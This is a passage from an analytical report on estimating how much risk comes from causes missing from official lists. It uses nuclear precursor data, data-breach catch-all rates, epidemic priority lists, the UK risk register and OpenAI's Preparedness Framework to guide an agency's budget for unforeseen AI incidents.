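The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a catch-all directly in his book *The Precipice*. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reports that he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years from unforeseen risks of human origin at about 1 in 30. His separate entry for "other" risks of human origin, at 1 in 50, covers named dangers such as nanotechnology and lasting dystopia, so only the unforeseen risks correspond to the agency's catch-all. He put unaligned AI at 1 in 10, and nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. By these estimates, an existential catastrophe is about 33 times as likely to come from unforeseen risks as from nuclear war.

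Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The essay calls even that surprisingly precise and suggests that someone might think about such a number for a decade and still not know how many zeros it should have. This disagreement matters for budgeting. The essay places unforeseen risks in the same range as engineered pandemics. If both get 1 in 30, the main entries add up to about 19 percent, and unforeseen risks make up 18 percent of that total. Changing only the unforeseen estimate by a factor of three either way gives it a share of about 7 to 39 percent. A factor of ten gives 2 to 68 percent, a range so wide that it would be almost no help to an agency deciding how much money to hold back.

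A commenter defended Ord's factor of three as a result of rounding. Rounding to the nearest power of ten can put an estimate off by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2. That may explain the estimates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, but not 1 in 30, which is not a power of ten. The commenter also observed that there are too few such events to test Ord's accuracy on them. One could test him on more ordinary events and hope that his skill carries over.

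Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, warn that putting numbers on such risks can easily lead to overconfidence. They distinguish estimates used to allocate resources from estimates used to raise awareness or justify more research. The second kind can be less accurate, and it is easy to misapply. Ord wrote partly for a general audience and offered his numbers as rough orders of magnitude. His numbers are reasonable grounds for taking unforeseen risks seriously, but a poor basis for choosing between $10 million and $40 million. They also cover every technology, while the agency is concerned only with AI.

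### A procedure for the agency

The agency can design its own survey to reduce these biases and measure what remains. It starts by giving each expert the frozen list with the planned defense beside each entry, which clarifies what the entry covers and reduces the ambiguity that Russo and Kolzow found.

Before giving any numbers, each expert works alone and writes down serious incidents that no entry on the list covers. The agency can prompt them with the common ways experts overlook paths to disaster, which Slovic and colleagues collected. For example, the designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realized that losing pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems, so the agency can ask which part of an AI system could disable another. Dams and levees encouraged building on flood plains until the average yearly damage was higher than before, so the agency can also ask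 how people will behave once they feel protected. The agency should keep the experts' new routes off the list until the survey is over, because adding them would change what "other" means.

This exercise could also push the estimate too high. Slovic and colleagues recount that leading scientists publicly raised remote risks from recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) and soon regretted it, because discussing the risks made them seem more likely regardless of the evidence. A randomly chosen third of the panel should therefore skip the exercise, so the agency can see how much it changes the answers.

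The agency then asks separately about "other": how many of the next 100 serious AI incidents will come by a route not on the list? It asks some experts instead how many will come by a listed route, and the average answers to the two questions should add up to 100. Both questions are only about the unlisted rate, *v*, so the agency also asks how much worse the average unlisted incident will be, which gives the ratio *r* needed to calculate *u*.

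Another group of experts divides the same 100 incidents among five options, with the listed routes gathered under four headings and everything else under "other". Suppose "other" averages 26 in this group and 38 among the experts who chose only between listed and unlisted. If both groups hold the same belief and lean equally towards an even split, the formula for partition dependence gives

38 = (1 − *w*)*b* + 50*w* and 26 = (1 − *w*)*b* + 20*w*.

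Subtracting one equation from the other gives 12 = 30*w*, so *w* is 0.4 and *b* is 30 percent. This removes the pull towards equal shares, but it does not account for routes the experts failed to think of.

To measure how much its experts forget, the agency can repeat the car experiment on its own panel. Suppose the experts with five options expect 10 of the 100 incidents to be voice-cloning scams. The agency gives a new group the same list without that entry, under the same four headings. "Other" should rise from 26 to 36, but suppose it rises only to 30. The new group has then accounted for only 4 of the 10 missing incidents. If experts overlook a familiar fraud this easily, they will probably do worse with routes that nobody has described, so 30 percent looks too low.

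Each expert should give a range as well as a single figure, and the agency should assume that the ranges are too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people gave ranges they were 98 percent sure of, the true value fell outside them 20 to 50 percent of the time. In another study they cite, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges contained it. The agency should also consider the whole range when it makes decisions. Rowe and Beard note that policymakers often reduce a range to its midpoint or dismiss a wide one as a sign of ignorance, even though a high upper end is itself a reason to pay attention.

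Finally, the agency compares the panel's 30 percent with its own record, in which 3 of 20 incidents, or 15 percent, came from unlisted routes. The experts should answer before they see this figure, or they will probably repeat it. The gap may be due to chance, since a true rate of 30 percent would still produce three or fewer unlisted incidents out of 20 about 11 percent of the time. It may also arise because the experts expect AI to change faster than it did while the agency was collecting its record. Twenty incidents are too few to show whether the panel's estimate is right, but older fields such as nuclear power have records long enough to test this kind of judgment more rigorously.

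## How often accidents came from causes left out of the analysis

Nuclear engineers have written risk assessments since the 1970s, and US regulators have checked them against what later went wrong in the plants. In the available figures for 1993 to 2010, between 19 and 30 percent of serious near misses involved something the assessments had left out. These near misses also seem to have been more dangerous than the rest, so the omitted causes account for a larger share of the total risk than those percentages suggest.

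### How the precursor program works

Core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to melt, is so rare that there are few cases to study. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore studies *precursors*, events that could have led to core damage if other things had also gone wrong. In 1978, a group reviewing the Reactor Safety Study, the assessment whose critics Kaplan and Garrick answered, urged the NRC to make more use of operating experience. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident.

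The program starts from the reports that plants must file when something goes wrong. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a contractor screens the reports and drops about 85 percent of them. For each remaining event, analysts match the failures to accident sequences in a computer model of the plant, then calculate the probability that the event would have led to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 1996, for example, a storm cut off outside power to the Catawba 2 reactor while one of its emergency generators was unavailable. Analysts put the probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000.

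Many precursors are hidden faults that inspectors find before anything happens. Analysts calculate how much each of these faults raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

One purpose of the program is to check whether risk assessments include the failures that occur at plants. Assessments already covered the kind of failure that occurred at Catawba.

### What the assessments had left out

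*Status of Accident Sequence Precursor and SPAR Model Development Programs* (Travers, 2002) reported that 19 percent of the accident precursors from 1994 to 2000 involved starting events or equipment problems that risk assessments did not typically model. At the Wolf Creek plant in 1996, frazil ice, small crystals that form in very cold moving water, built up on the water intake screens. The reactor shut down and lost part of its emergency water supply while a steam-driven backup pump was also out of action. That same year, concrete sealant injected into a water tunnel at the LaSalle plant fouled the cooling systems of both reactors.

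Both events threatened the supply of cooling water, which engineers had always worried about, so whether they count as omissions depends on how specific the causes on the list are. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) summarizes a risk assessment for the Swiss plant Leibstadt that lists a plugged water intake. The ice at Wolf Creek would probably count as listed in that assessment. As before, the useful test is whether the planned defense would have worked. A spare pump is a good defense against a pump failure, but it doesn't help much if ice blocks the water that both pumps need.

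Travers lists the omissions in eight entries, which cover 14 reactors because some faults affected several reactors at one site. The program counts each reactor separately, so the 19 percent is 14 precursors out of about 74. An error in calibrating water-level instruments at Oconee counts three times. The agency's rule would count it once, just as it would count a campaign with several victims once. Three of the eight entries, or six of the 14 precursors, involve the same possibility, that a burst high-pressure pipe could disable safety equipment elsewhere in the plant.

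Engineers knew that pipes could burst. The 19 percent therefore measures what was missing from risk assessments, a broader category than what nobody had imagined. This measure suits the agency because its definition of "unlisted" also depends on the written list.

### Why the later figures are higher

Later reports give higher rates. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2004) put the share at about 20 percent for fiscal years 1994 to 2002, and Reyes's 2005 report of the same title put it at about 26 percent for 1993 to 2004. Wheatley and colleagues report 30 percent for 2000 to 2010, which they attribute to the NRC's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (2010).

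The apparent steady rise in these figures is not enough to conclude that the assessments were getting worse, because the figures do not all measure the same thing. Travers asked what risk assessments typically modeled, while Reyes asked what the assessment for the particular plant had modeled. Wheatley and colleagues' figure refers to the NRC's own models. The periods also overlap, and the program widened its scope, which added 23 precursors that it would not have analyzed in the late 1990s. The rate in a single year can also be far from the average. Going by the events Reyes listed in 2004, 6 of the 14 precursors in fiscal year 2002, or 43 percent, involved omissions. A planner can reasonably take 20 to 30 percent from these reports.

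The true rate could be higher. Most of the screening criteria name familiar problems, such as a loss of outside power. One criterion lets reviewers keep any other event they think could have led to core damage, but they may still miss an event unlike anything they have seen. The NRC also did not freeze the lists, so a failure that a plant added to its risk assessment before the staff made the comparison would have counted as listed.

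Some omissions, however, were deliberate. Many of the models covered only failures inside the plant during normal operation and left out fires, floods and earthquakes. At Oconee, for example, inspectors found a large water pipe that could have broken in an earthquake and flooded a building. Reyes cautioned that an omission does not always require analysts to model the failure explicitly. If the agency knowingly leaves a route off its list, it should record the reason, since it doesn't need to pay for a search for a route it already knows about.

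A longer list of causes can still be incomplete. The Leibstadt assessment has more than 200 starting events, 4,260 fault trees and over 10,000 pages of documentation. Wheatley and colleagues nevertheless call completeness perhaps the most fundamental problem with such assessments, because nobody can prove that they include every accident sequence.

### The omitted causes were more dangerous

The precursor reports also contain evidence about *r*, the ratio of the average harm from an unlisted event to that from a listed one. They give the probability of core damage, which a planner can use as a rough substitute for harm.

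In 2005, Reyes added up the risk from 163 precursors between 1993 and 2004, counting each long-lasting fault in every year it existed. Four precursors made up 47 percent of the total, and all four appear in the 2004 list of omissions. Two were at Point Beach, where a loss of compressed air would have closed the valves protecting the backup water pumps. This could have destroyed the pumps, and the same loss of air might have disabled the alternative way of cooling the reactor. The other two were at Cook, where a burst pipe could have damaged several safety systems. These flaws had existed since the plants were built.

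Three significant precursors made up another 27 percent. An operating error at Wolf Creek in 1994, which drained water from the reactor's cooling system, had a core-damage probability of 3 in 1,000. A combination of faults at Davis-Besse in 2002, including corrosion of the reactor vessel's lid, had a probability of 6 in 1,000, and the storm at Catawba had a probability of 2 in 1,000. Wolf Creek and Davis-Besse are both in the list of omissions, and together they account for about 22 of the 27 percentage points.

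Omitted causes were therefore behind at least 69 percent of the measured risk, although they made up only about 26 percent of the precursors. Rearranging the earlier formula for *u* gives

*r* = [*u* / (1 − *u*)] / [*v* / (1 − *v*)] = (0.69 / 0.31) / (0.26 / 0.74) ≈ 6.3.

By this measure, the average omitted precursor was at least six times as dangerous as the average one the assessments covered. Much of that difference comes from counting the old design flaws again each year. If each fault is counted only once, the omitted share is still at least 47 percent by a rough calculation, and *r* is about 2.5.

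Both results depend mostly on a handful of events, so another decade could look quite different. But *r* could plausibly exceed 1 because engineers add backups for the failures they have thought of, and an overlooked failure may disable the backups too, as could have happened at Point Beach. The agency's payments failure was similar, because every bank relied on the same AI model. The agency's unlisted rate of 15 percent gives a *u* of about 31 percent with an *r* of 2.5, and about 53 percent with an *r* of 6.3.

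### Events that were too hard to analyze

The program once had a category for "Potentially Significant Events Considered Impractical to Analyze". Reyes reported in 2004 that this category held about 25 percent of the events in the program's database for 1969 to 1994. Treating all of them as unforeseen would lead to the conclusion that a quarter of the events had fallen outside the risk assessments.

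That would be a mistake, because the category describes a problem with the analysis. Reyes explained that staff used it when they lacked information about an event or could not reasonably model it with the detail and resources available. If a plant reports that a valve stuck but nobody can establish for how long, analysts cannot calculate a probability for that failure, even though valve failures may be on every list of possible causes. An unforeseen event, by contrast, may be easy to analyze once it has happened.

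The later history supports the distinction. Staff put only two events in this category between 1995 and 2004. By then they had begun to visit plants, consult experts and extend their models to fit unusual events. If the category had mainly measured omissions, the omission rate should also have fallen almost to zero, but it stayed at about a fifth or more. Some older events may have been both unforeseen and hard to analyze, and the totals do not separate them.

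AI incident reports are often vague about what went wrong, so the agency needs a similar category. When its coders cannot tell which route an incident took, they should mark it "not enough information", leave it out of the unlisted rate, and report how many such cases there are. With 5 such cases in addition to the 20 coded incidents, the unlisted rate could be anywhere from 3/25 to 8/25, or 12 to 32 percent.

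### Calculated risk and actual accidents

Another way to test a risk assessment is to compare the number of accidents it predicts with the number that happen. Wheatley and colleagues count five core-damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. International guidelines limit core-damage accidents to 1 in 10,000 reactor-years for older plants, which would mean 1.5 accidents over that time, and 1 in 100,000 for new plants, which would mean 0.15.

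The older limit is the fairer comparison because all five accidents happened at older plants. If the three Fukushima reactors count as one accident, the total is three, twice the expected number. With so few accidents, that excess could be due to chance.

Even a real excess would not show that the lists were incomplete, because analysts may have included a hazard but set its probability too low. Siu, Compton and colleagues (2016), in *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake*, note that risk analysts generally discounted floods from outside the plant before Fukushima. The profession already knew about this hazard, since such floods had struck plants at Blayais in France in 1999 and Madras in India in 2004.

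NASA's work on spacecraft groups the two problems together as "unknown and underappreciated" risk. In *Developing probabilistic safety performance margins for unknown and underappreciated risks* (2016), Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett draw on experience with spacecraft, reactors and aircraft, and propose that engineers leave a margin between a new system's calculated risk and the limit it has to meet, to cover whatever the calculation misses.

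The Space Shuttle shows why a new system needs such a margin. Before the Challenger accident in 1986, some NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. Challenger broke up on the program's 25th flight, and the program ended with two losses in 135 flights. NASA analysts later estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. Most of the gap probably came from hazards that were known but underestimated. Engineers had seen damage to the booster seals before Challenger, and foam had struck shuttles on many flights before a foam strike destroyed Columbia in 2003.

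The agency can use a margin of this kind, but it has to divide the margin between listed and unlisted routes before calculating *u*. Suppose its four listed entries add up to $8 billion of expected harm, and experience with other new technologies suggests that the true total is double that. If half of the extra $8 billion comes from listed routes whose probabilities were too low, unlisted routes account for $4 billion of the $16 billion total, and *u* is 25 percent. Attributing all of the extra harm to unlisted routes would overstate *u* at 50 percent.

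The gap also tends to narrow as people gain experience. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that the frequency of core damage at US plants fell about 100-fold after Three Mile Island, and attribute the drop to improved equipment and learning. A margin based on a system's first years could therefore be much too large for its later ones.

### Problems that came to light late

Drug regulators keep good records of safety problems that appear after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32 percent) were withdrawn for safety reasons, received a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) or prompted a safety announcement from the regulator.

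The figure is close to the 30 percent from nuclear power, but it measures how often problems were discovered late. Downing and colleagues did not check whether reviewers had already considered each problem. For example, a reviewer may have suspected liver damage from the start, but the trials may have been too small to confirm it. Measuring how often reviewers overlooked a problem would require comparing the later problems with the concerns they recorded before approval.

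The agency's record may be too short to include problems that take years to surface. The median time to a drug's first safety action was 4.2 years, so a study that stopped after four years would have missed more than half of the affected drugs. The Point Beach flaw went unnoticed for decades. The agency should therefore state how long it watched for incidents after freezing its list, and expect the incident count to rise.

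| Record | What served as the list | Denominator and period | Grain | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travers | Failures that US plant assessments typically modeled | Precursors, 1994–2000 | Starting events and equipment problems | 19% | Omission |
| Reyes, 2004 report | The plant's own assessment | Precursors, fiscal years 1994–2002 | Starting events and ways of failing | About 20% | Omission |
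| Reyes, 2005 report | The plant's own assessment | Precursors, fiscal years 1993–2004 | Starting events and ways of failing | About 26% | Omission |
| Wheatley and colleagues | The NRC's models | Precursors, 2000–2010 | Whole precursor events | 30% | Omission |
| NRC events set aside | None | Events in the program's database, 1969–1994 | Whole events | About 25% | Difficulty of analysis |
| Downing and colleagues | None | 222 drugs approved 2001–2010, median follow-up 11.7 years | Any serious safety action on a drug | 32% | Late discovery |

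Only the first four rates are close to the agency's *v*, and they all come from nuclear power. Nuclear engineers had studied a few similar reactor designs for decades, so they probably overlooked less than AI planners do, which would lower the rate. But their lists were also much more detailed than the agency's, which would raise it, because a more detailed list gives an event more ways to count as an omission. We can't tell from the nuclear record which effect is larger. The record also consists almost entirely of accidents and mistakes, such as the ice in the intake at Wolf Creek, which the risk assessment had left out. An attacker, by contrast, could choose a route because the defenders had left it out of their analysis.

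## How often attacks, epidemics and emergencies fell outside the official list

Security companies, health agencies and governments also keep lists of threats, many of them deliberate attacks. The largest of these records covers data breaches. By 2020, 22 percent of the breaches in one annual survey fell outside its named categories, but most of these were familiar email frauds that had no category of their own. Epidemics and national emergencies are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that whether a disaster counts as foreseen can depend on a single decision about how broadly to define a category.

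### Breaches that fitted no pattern

Verizon, a US telecommunications company, gathers reports of security incidents from dozens of organizations for its annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). It defines a breach as an incident in which data definitely reached an unauthorized person. In 2014 its analysts sorted ten years of incidents into nine patterns, such as cyber-espionage, attacks on web applications, and lost or stolen equipment. They put the rest in a category called "Everything Else". According to Verizon's *Data Breach Incident Classification Patterns* (2019), the nine patterns covered 92 percent of the incidents.

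That figure doesn't test foresight, because the analysts derived the patterns from the same incidents. The later figures are a better test, since the company kept the nine patterns until 2021 and they worked much like a frozen list for several years. "Everything Else" held 308 of the 2,216 breaches in Verizon's *DBIR 2018 Report* (2018) and 241 of the 2,013 in Verizon's *2019 DBIR* (2019). Verizon's *Incident classification patterns and subsets*, part of the 2020 report, put the share at 22 percent. Analysts then drew up seven new patterns. Of the 5,258 breaches in Verizon's *2021 DBIR Executive Brief* (2021), 38 fitted none of them, according to Verizon's *Everything Else*.

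| Year of report | Patterns in use | Share of breaches in "Everything Else" |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Nine, from 2014 | 14% |
| 2019 | Nine, from 2014 | 12% |
| 2020 | Nine, from 2014 | 22% |
| 2021 | Seven, new that year | 0.7% |

The share is lower if the planner counts all incidents instead of only breaches. In the 2020 report, it was 15 percent of incidents and 22 percent of breaches. Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with junk traffic until it stops responding, made up 40 percent of incidents in the 2018 report and none of the breaches. Counting many routine attacks in the denominator can make almost any list look complete, though the agency's damage threshold gives some protection against this.

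Verizon's running totals are less trustworthy than its yearly figures. In 2018, Verizon reported that 6 percent of some 333,000 incidents since the survey began, or about 20,000, had fallen outside the patterns. A year later it reported 1.5 percent of 375,000, or about 5,600. Adding a year of data cannot reduce the number of incidents outside the patterns, so the analysts must have changed either the classification or the set of incidents they were counting.

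### Familiar frauds without a category

Many of the breaches in "Everything Else" were of well-known kinds. In the 2018 report, 32 percent of the breaches in the category involved pretexting for money, in which a criminal invents a story to obtain a payment or information, and 15 percent involved phishing. Verizon discussed both at length elsewhere in the report. If the two groups did not overlap, the rest of the category made up about 7 percent of all breaches in the report, and many of those were put there only because the reports of them lacked detail.

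Seven percent is therefore a rough upper limit on how often attackers did something unfamiliar that year, but only with categories this broad. A completely new way of attacking a web application would still have counted as a web application attack. The agency's list is much narrower, so a larger share of the same breaches would probably have fallen outside it.

The catch-all's share rose to 22 percent in 2020 because phishing had grown and some of the named patterns had shrunk. For example, Verizon recorded about 30 cases of criminals attaching card-reading devices to cash machines and fuel pumps, down from a peak of 206 in 2013. When a listed kind of attack becomes rarer, the catch-all's share rises even if its number of cases stays the same. The mix of organizations that supply data also changes from year to year, and one crime spree can distort a total. Breaches of payment terminals in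 hotels and restaurants fell from 307 to 40 between the 2018 and 2019 reports, largely because no big spree occurred in the second period.

Verizon's analysts rebuilt their set of incident patterns after the catch-all, for incidents that fit no other pattern, became one of the three most common in several industries. *Incident Classification Patterns* (2021) explains that they ran a clustering algorithm, which groups records with similar features, on a database of more than 800,000 rows. The algorithm produced a new pattern called Social Engineering, which included email fraud. The analysts also retired cyber-espionage as a separate pattern, partly because a company's defenses work the same way whether the intruder is a spy or a criminal.

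The analysts moved card skimming the other way, from one of the nine patterns into "Everything Else", because it had become so rare. It accounted for 20 of the 38 breaches in that category in 2021, and another three involved paper records scattered by a fire, a hurricane and a tornado. A catch-all can therefore hold threats that planners know well but now rarely see, so its size alone does not show how many surprises there were.

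The fall from 22 percent to 0.7 percent came from rewriting the list after the events. The analysts used the 2021 data to finish the new patterns, so the good fit in that year was not a test, and neither was the 92 percent in 2014. The agency will face the same temptation whenever it updates its list, which is another reason to keep every dated version.

The new patterns may already be going out of date. In Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the catch-all "Everything Else" is again among the three most common breach patterns in at least four industries, including transportation and mining. This is weak evidence that the catch-all is large, since System Intrusion alone accounts for 60 percent of all breaches and the third most common pattern may have only a small share.

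Weak evidence suggests that the misfits also cost more than average, which would make *r* greater than 1. Verizon cites FBI data in which the median loss was $24,439 for email frauds against businesses and $7,611 for computer data breaches, a ratio of about 3.2. But *r* compares average losses, and a few very large losses can pull an average far from the median. In addition, many of the email frauds had been classified under the web application pattern, so the figures don't really compare unlisted attacks with listed ones.

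### Attacks that investigators could not trace

"Everything Else" also included cases with too little information to classify, much like the nuclear events that were too hard to analyze. In the education sector, for instance, Verizon placed some break-ins to mail servers there because investigators could not tell whether the intruder had used a stolen password. If the intruder had, the route was an old one that any list would have included.

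Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates intrusions and reports how the attackers got in. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) attributes 32 percent of intrusions in 2025 to exploits, which take advantage of flaws in software. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) notes that the figures on entry points cover only investigations "where a vector could be identified", so the 32 percent is calculated without the intrusions whose entry point is unknown.

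Suppose a firm handles 500 intrusions and cannot trace 100 of them. If 128 of the other 400 began with an exploit, those 128 make up 32 percent of the traced cases and about 26 percent of the total. Neither percentage shows what share of cases went untraced, so Mandiant's figures for exploits and phishing cannot supply a rate for unknown entry points. Even a reliable rate for unknown entry points would not measure how often attackers used a route missing from the official list, because investigators can also fail to trace a listed route. Intruders may erase the logs, or one group may break in and pass its access to another, a practice that Mandiant reports is growing. An investigator who arrives late may then find the second group but no trace of how the first got in.

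The agency would give such cases its "not enough information" code. Counting them as unlisted would reward poor record-keeping with a bigger search budget.

### Epidemics and "Disease X"

The World Health Organization (WHO) published a list of priority diseases in 2017 and reassessed it in 2018, to guide research on vaccines and treatments. The blog post Avian Flu Diary's *WHO Releases 2024 Pathogens Prioritization Report* (2024) gives the entries:

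- Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever
- Ebola and Marburg virus disease
- Lassa fever
- MERS and SARS, two diseases caused by coronaviruses
- Nipah and related diseases
- Rift Valley fever
- Zika
- Disease X.

The last entry, Disease X, is a catch-all. CIDRAP's *Scientists start work on WHO priority pathogen list revisions*, from an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, describes it as an unknown pathogen that could cause a serious international epidemic. Including it was sensible because it gave researchers a reason to work on methods they could adapt to a new disease. But anyone checking how often epidemics fell outside the list has to leave Disease X out, because otherwise every epidemic would count as being on the list.

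To count omissions, an analyst also needs a set of outbreaks chosen without reference to the list, such as those WHO has formally declared international health emergencies. Between the 2018 list and its next revision in July 2024, WHO declared three such emergencies, for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2019, Covid-19 in 2020 and mpox in 2022. The list included Ebola but not mpox. Covid-19 is harder to classify because the disease was new, but its virus is closely related to the SARS virus, which was listed.

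Only some of the defenses planned for SARS would also have worked against Covid-19. Scientists had already learned from the MERS virus how to stabilize the protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells, and several Covid-19 vaccines relied on that work. Isolating people with symptoms worked well against SARS because patients were infectious mostly after they became visibly ill, but many people with Covid-19 passed it on before they had symptoms. Covid-19 was therefore arguably a listed threat for vaccine research, but not for isolation plans.

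Depending on that decision, the list missed one or two of the three emergencies. Three events are far too few to give a meaningful percentage. The omission of mpox may also have been partly deliberate, because the list was for diseases in urgent need of research and smallpox vaccines already offered some protection against mpox.

WHO had planned to update the list in 2020, but the pandemic delayed the revision. The new version, WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), was much broader. More than 200 scientists from over 50 countries assessed 1,652 pathogens in 28 families of viruses and one core group of bacteria. They rated whole families as well as individual pathogens by their potential to cause an international emergency. According to CIDRAP's *Global leaders stress importance of broad-based, cooperative research*, WHO included families to prepare for unanticipated threats as well as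 expected ones. Scientists can study a "prototype" pathogen from each family and apply what they learn to its relatives, including undiscovered ones.

Listing whole families moves part of Disease X onto the list, because a new coronavirus is covered before anyone has found it. But a list of 28 families will rarely miss an epidemic, so an epidemic's presence on the list doesn't show that preparations were good. A family may also be too broad for some defenses. Yellow fever and Zika viruses belong to the same family, but the yellow fever vaccine does not protect people from Zika.

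WHO therefore also kept a narrower level. Scientific American's *These Pathogens Could Spark the Next Pandemic, Scientists Warn* reports that the scientists named more than 30 priority pathogens, including the group of coronaviruses that contains the one that causes Covid-19. The agency could likewise use both levels, for example by funding research on all attacks that hide instructions in text an AI assistant reads, while still listing web pages, emails and shared documents separately wherever they need different safeguards.

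The new list also included mpox, and WHO declared a second mpox emergency two weeks after publishing the list. The agency would still code the outbreak as unlisted, because it had been spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo since 2023, when the old list was in force.

### The ash cloud and the wrong pandemic

The British government published its first National Risk Register in 2008, as the public version of a classified assessment of emergencies that might strike the country. Several later disasters fitted entries already in the register. It covered pandemic influenza before the swine flu pandemic of 2009, flooding before the severe floods of early 2014, and attacks on crowded places before a bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester in 2017.

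The UK's National Risk Register did not cover volcanic ash in April 2010, when ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed most of British airspace for nearly six days. The government had issued a new edition the month before. The 2012 edition had entries for volcanic eruptions, so an analyst who used it to check whether the ash cloud had been listed beforehand would wrongly conclude that it had.

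The ash cloud was unlisted even though experts had known about the danger for decades. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet flew into volcanic ash over Indonesia and temporarily lost power in all four engines. By 2010 Britain's weather service, another part of the government, was running a center that forecast the movement of ash. One missing defense, an agreed limit on how much ash an engine could safely tolerate, was fairly simple. Existing guidance was to avoid ash altogether, and flights resumed after regulators and manufacturers agreed on a limit.

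These four cases do not give a rate, because they are a selection of well-known emergencies and a different selection could make the register look much better or much worse. Calculating a rate would require a complete list of major British emergencies since 2008, compiled by someone who had not consulted the register, and a rule for matching each emergency to the edition in force at the time.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Ministers and officials had planned for influenza for years. Their only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was based on the assumption that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it concentrated on coping with the illness. The Inquiry criticized the strategy for putting too little emphasis on prevention. The government had also stockpiled antiviral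 drugs for influenza, which were useless against a coronavirus.

The register listed pandemics, but not the kind Covid-19 caused. However, the 2017 edition had a separate entry for emerging infectious diseases, with a scenario of up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. A coder could reasonably classify it as either an unlisted variant of pandemic influenza or a listed emerging disease whose damage the government had grossly underestimated.

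That choice has little effect on the unlisted rate, *v*, but it can greatly change the residual share, *u*. Suppose a country has ten emergencies, and one of them, a pandemic, causes 90 percent of the total damage. Moving the pandemic from "listed" to "unlisted" raises *v* by 10 percentage points and *u* by 90. When a single event causes most of the losses, the agency should calculate *u* both ways and publish both results, because an average would describe neither case.

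The Inquiry recommended that planners assess a wider range of scenarios and rely less on a single "reasonable worst case". The agency can do this with little effort by writing several variants under each important entry and asking whether the planned defense would work against each one. This check could have shown, before the money was spent, that a pandemic defense depended on drugs for one virus.

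### Lists that attackers can read

Human attackers, unlike volcanic ash or influenza, try to avoid detection, so these records miss some of their successes. Verizon reported that cyber-espionage fell from 13.5 to 3.2 percent of breaches in a year and acknowledged that undetected or unreported attacks could explain part of the drop in numbers. Attacks by unfamiliar routes are probably easier to miss than familiar ones, which would make the recorded rate of unlisted attacks too low.

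Attackers can also change their methods faster than committees revise their lists, and may move to routes that defenders have neglected. Mandiant found that phishing by telephone had become the second most common way into its clients' systems in 2025, at 11 percent of the cases it could trace, while phishing by email continued to decline. The agency should list the two separately rather than together as "phishing", because an email filter can't stop a caller who persuades the help desk to reset a password. A six-year gap between revisions, such as WHO's, would be much too long for this kind of threat.

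Publishing a narrow list lets attackers see which routes the defenders have prepared for and, by omission, which they have not. For this reason, the British register described malicious attacks only in general terms and left the details in the classified version. Outsiders therefore cannot use the public register to check how well the government foresaw particular attacks. The agency can avoid this problem by publishing its broad headings and giving the full, dated list to an independent auditor. The auditor can later compare incidents with the detailed entries and publish how often they fell outside the list, without revealing the routes.

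## Checking AI risk lists against the incidents of 2025 and 2026

AI developers have published dated lists of risks since 2023, so planners can now check some of these lists against later events. All five incidents checked below fit a broad heading on OpenAI's list, such as autonomous cyberattack. But at least two of them started in a developer's own tests, which OpenAI had not listed as a place where an attack could start.

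### OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk as they emerge". Its Preparedness team was to watch for these, argue for adding them, and report every month to the company's leaders and board.

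The team did some of this work in public through an OpenAI contest for "less obvious areas of concern", which gave $25,000 in credits for OpenAI's services to each of the ten best entries. Aleksander Madry, who led the team, repeated the commitment in a statement to the US Senate. In a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, he warned that a company can carefully evaluate everything that is "natural for you to check" and still miss something important. But the contest asked for ideas about preventing catastrophic misuse, which steered entrants towards hostile users and away from accidents inside an AI company.

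The 2023 document also contained a sample scorecard with a row for "Unknown Unknowns", rated "Low" both before and after safeguards. OpenAI said all the ratings were illustrative. It sketched tests that could support the ratings in the four named categories, such as whether a model could write a phishing email that fooled employees, but none for the fifth row. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" scenario presents the same difficulty. Such a row is easy to add, but rating it "Low" requires evidence, and OpenAI did not explain where that evidence would come from.

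### What happened to the commitment

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, no longer includes the commitment to search for unknown unknowns. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". A log at the end of the new version lists twelve key changes, but not the removal of this commitment. The log does include the removal of persuasion from the framework, which Goldman and Kahn (2025) put in their headline in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

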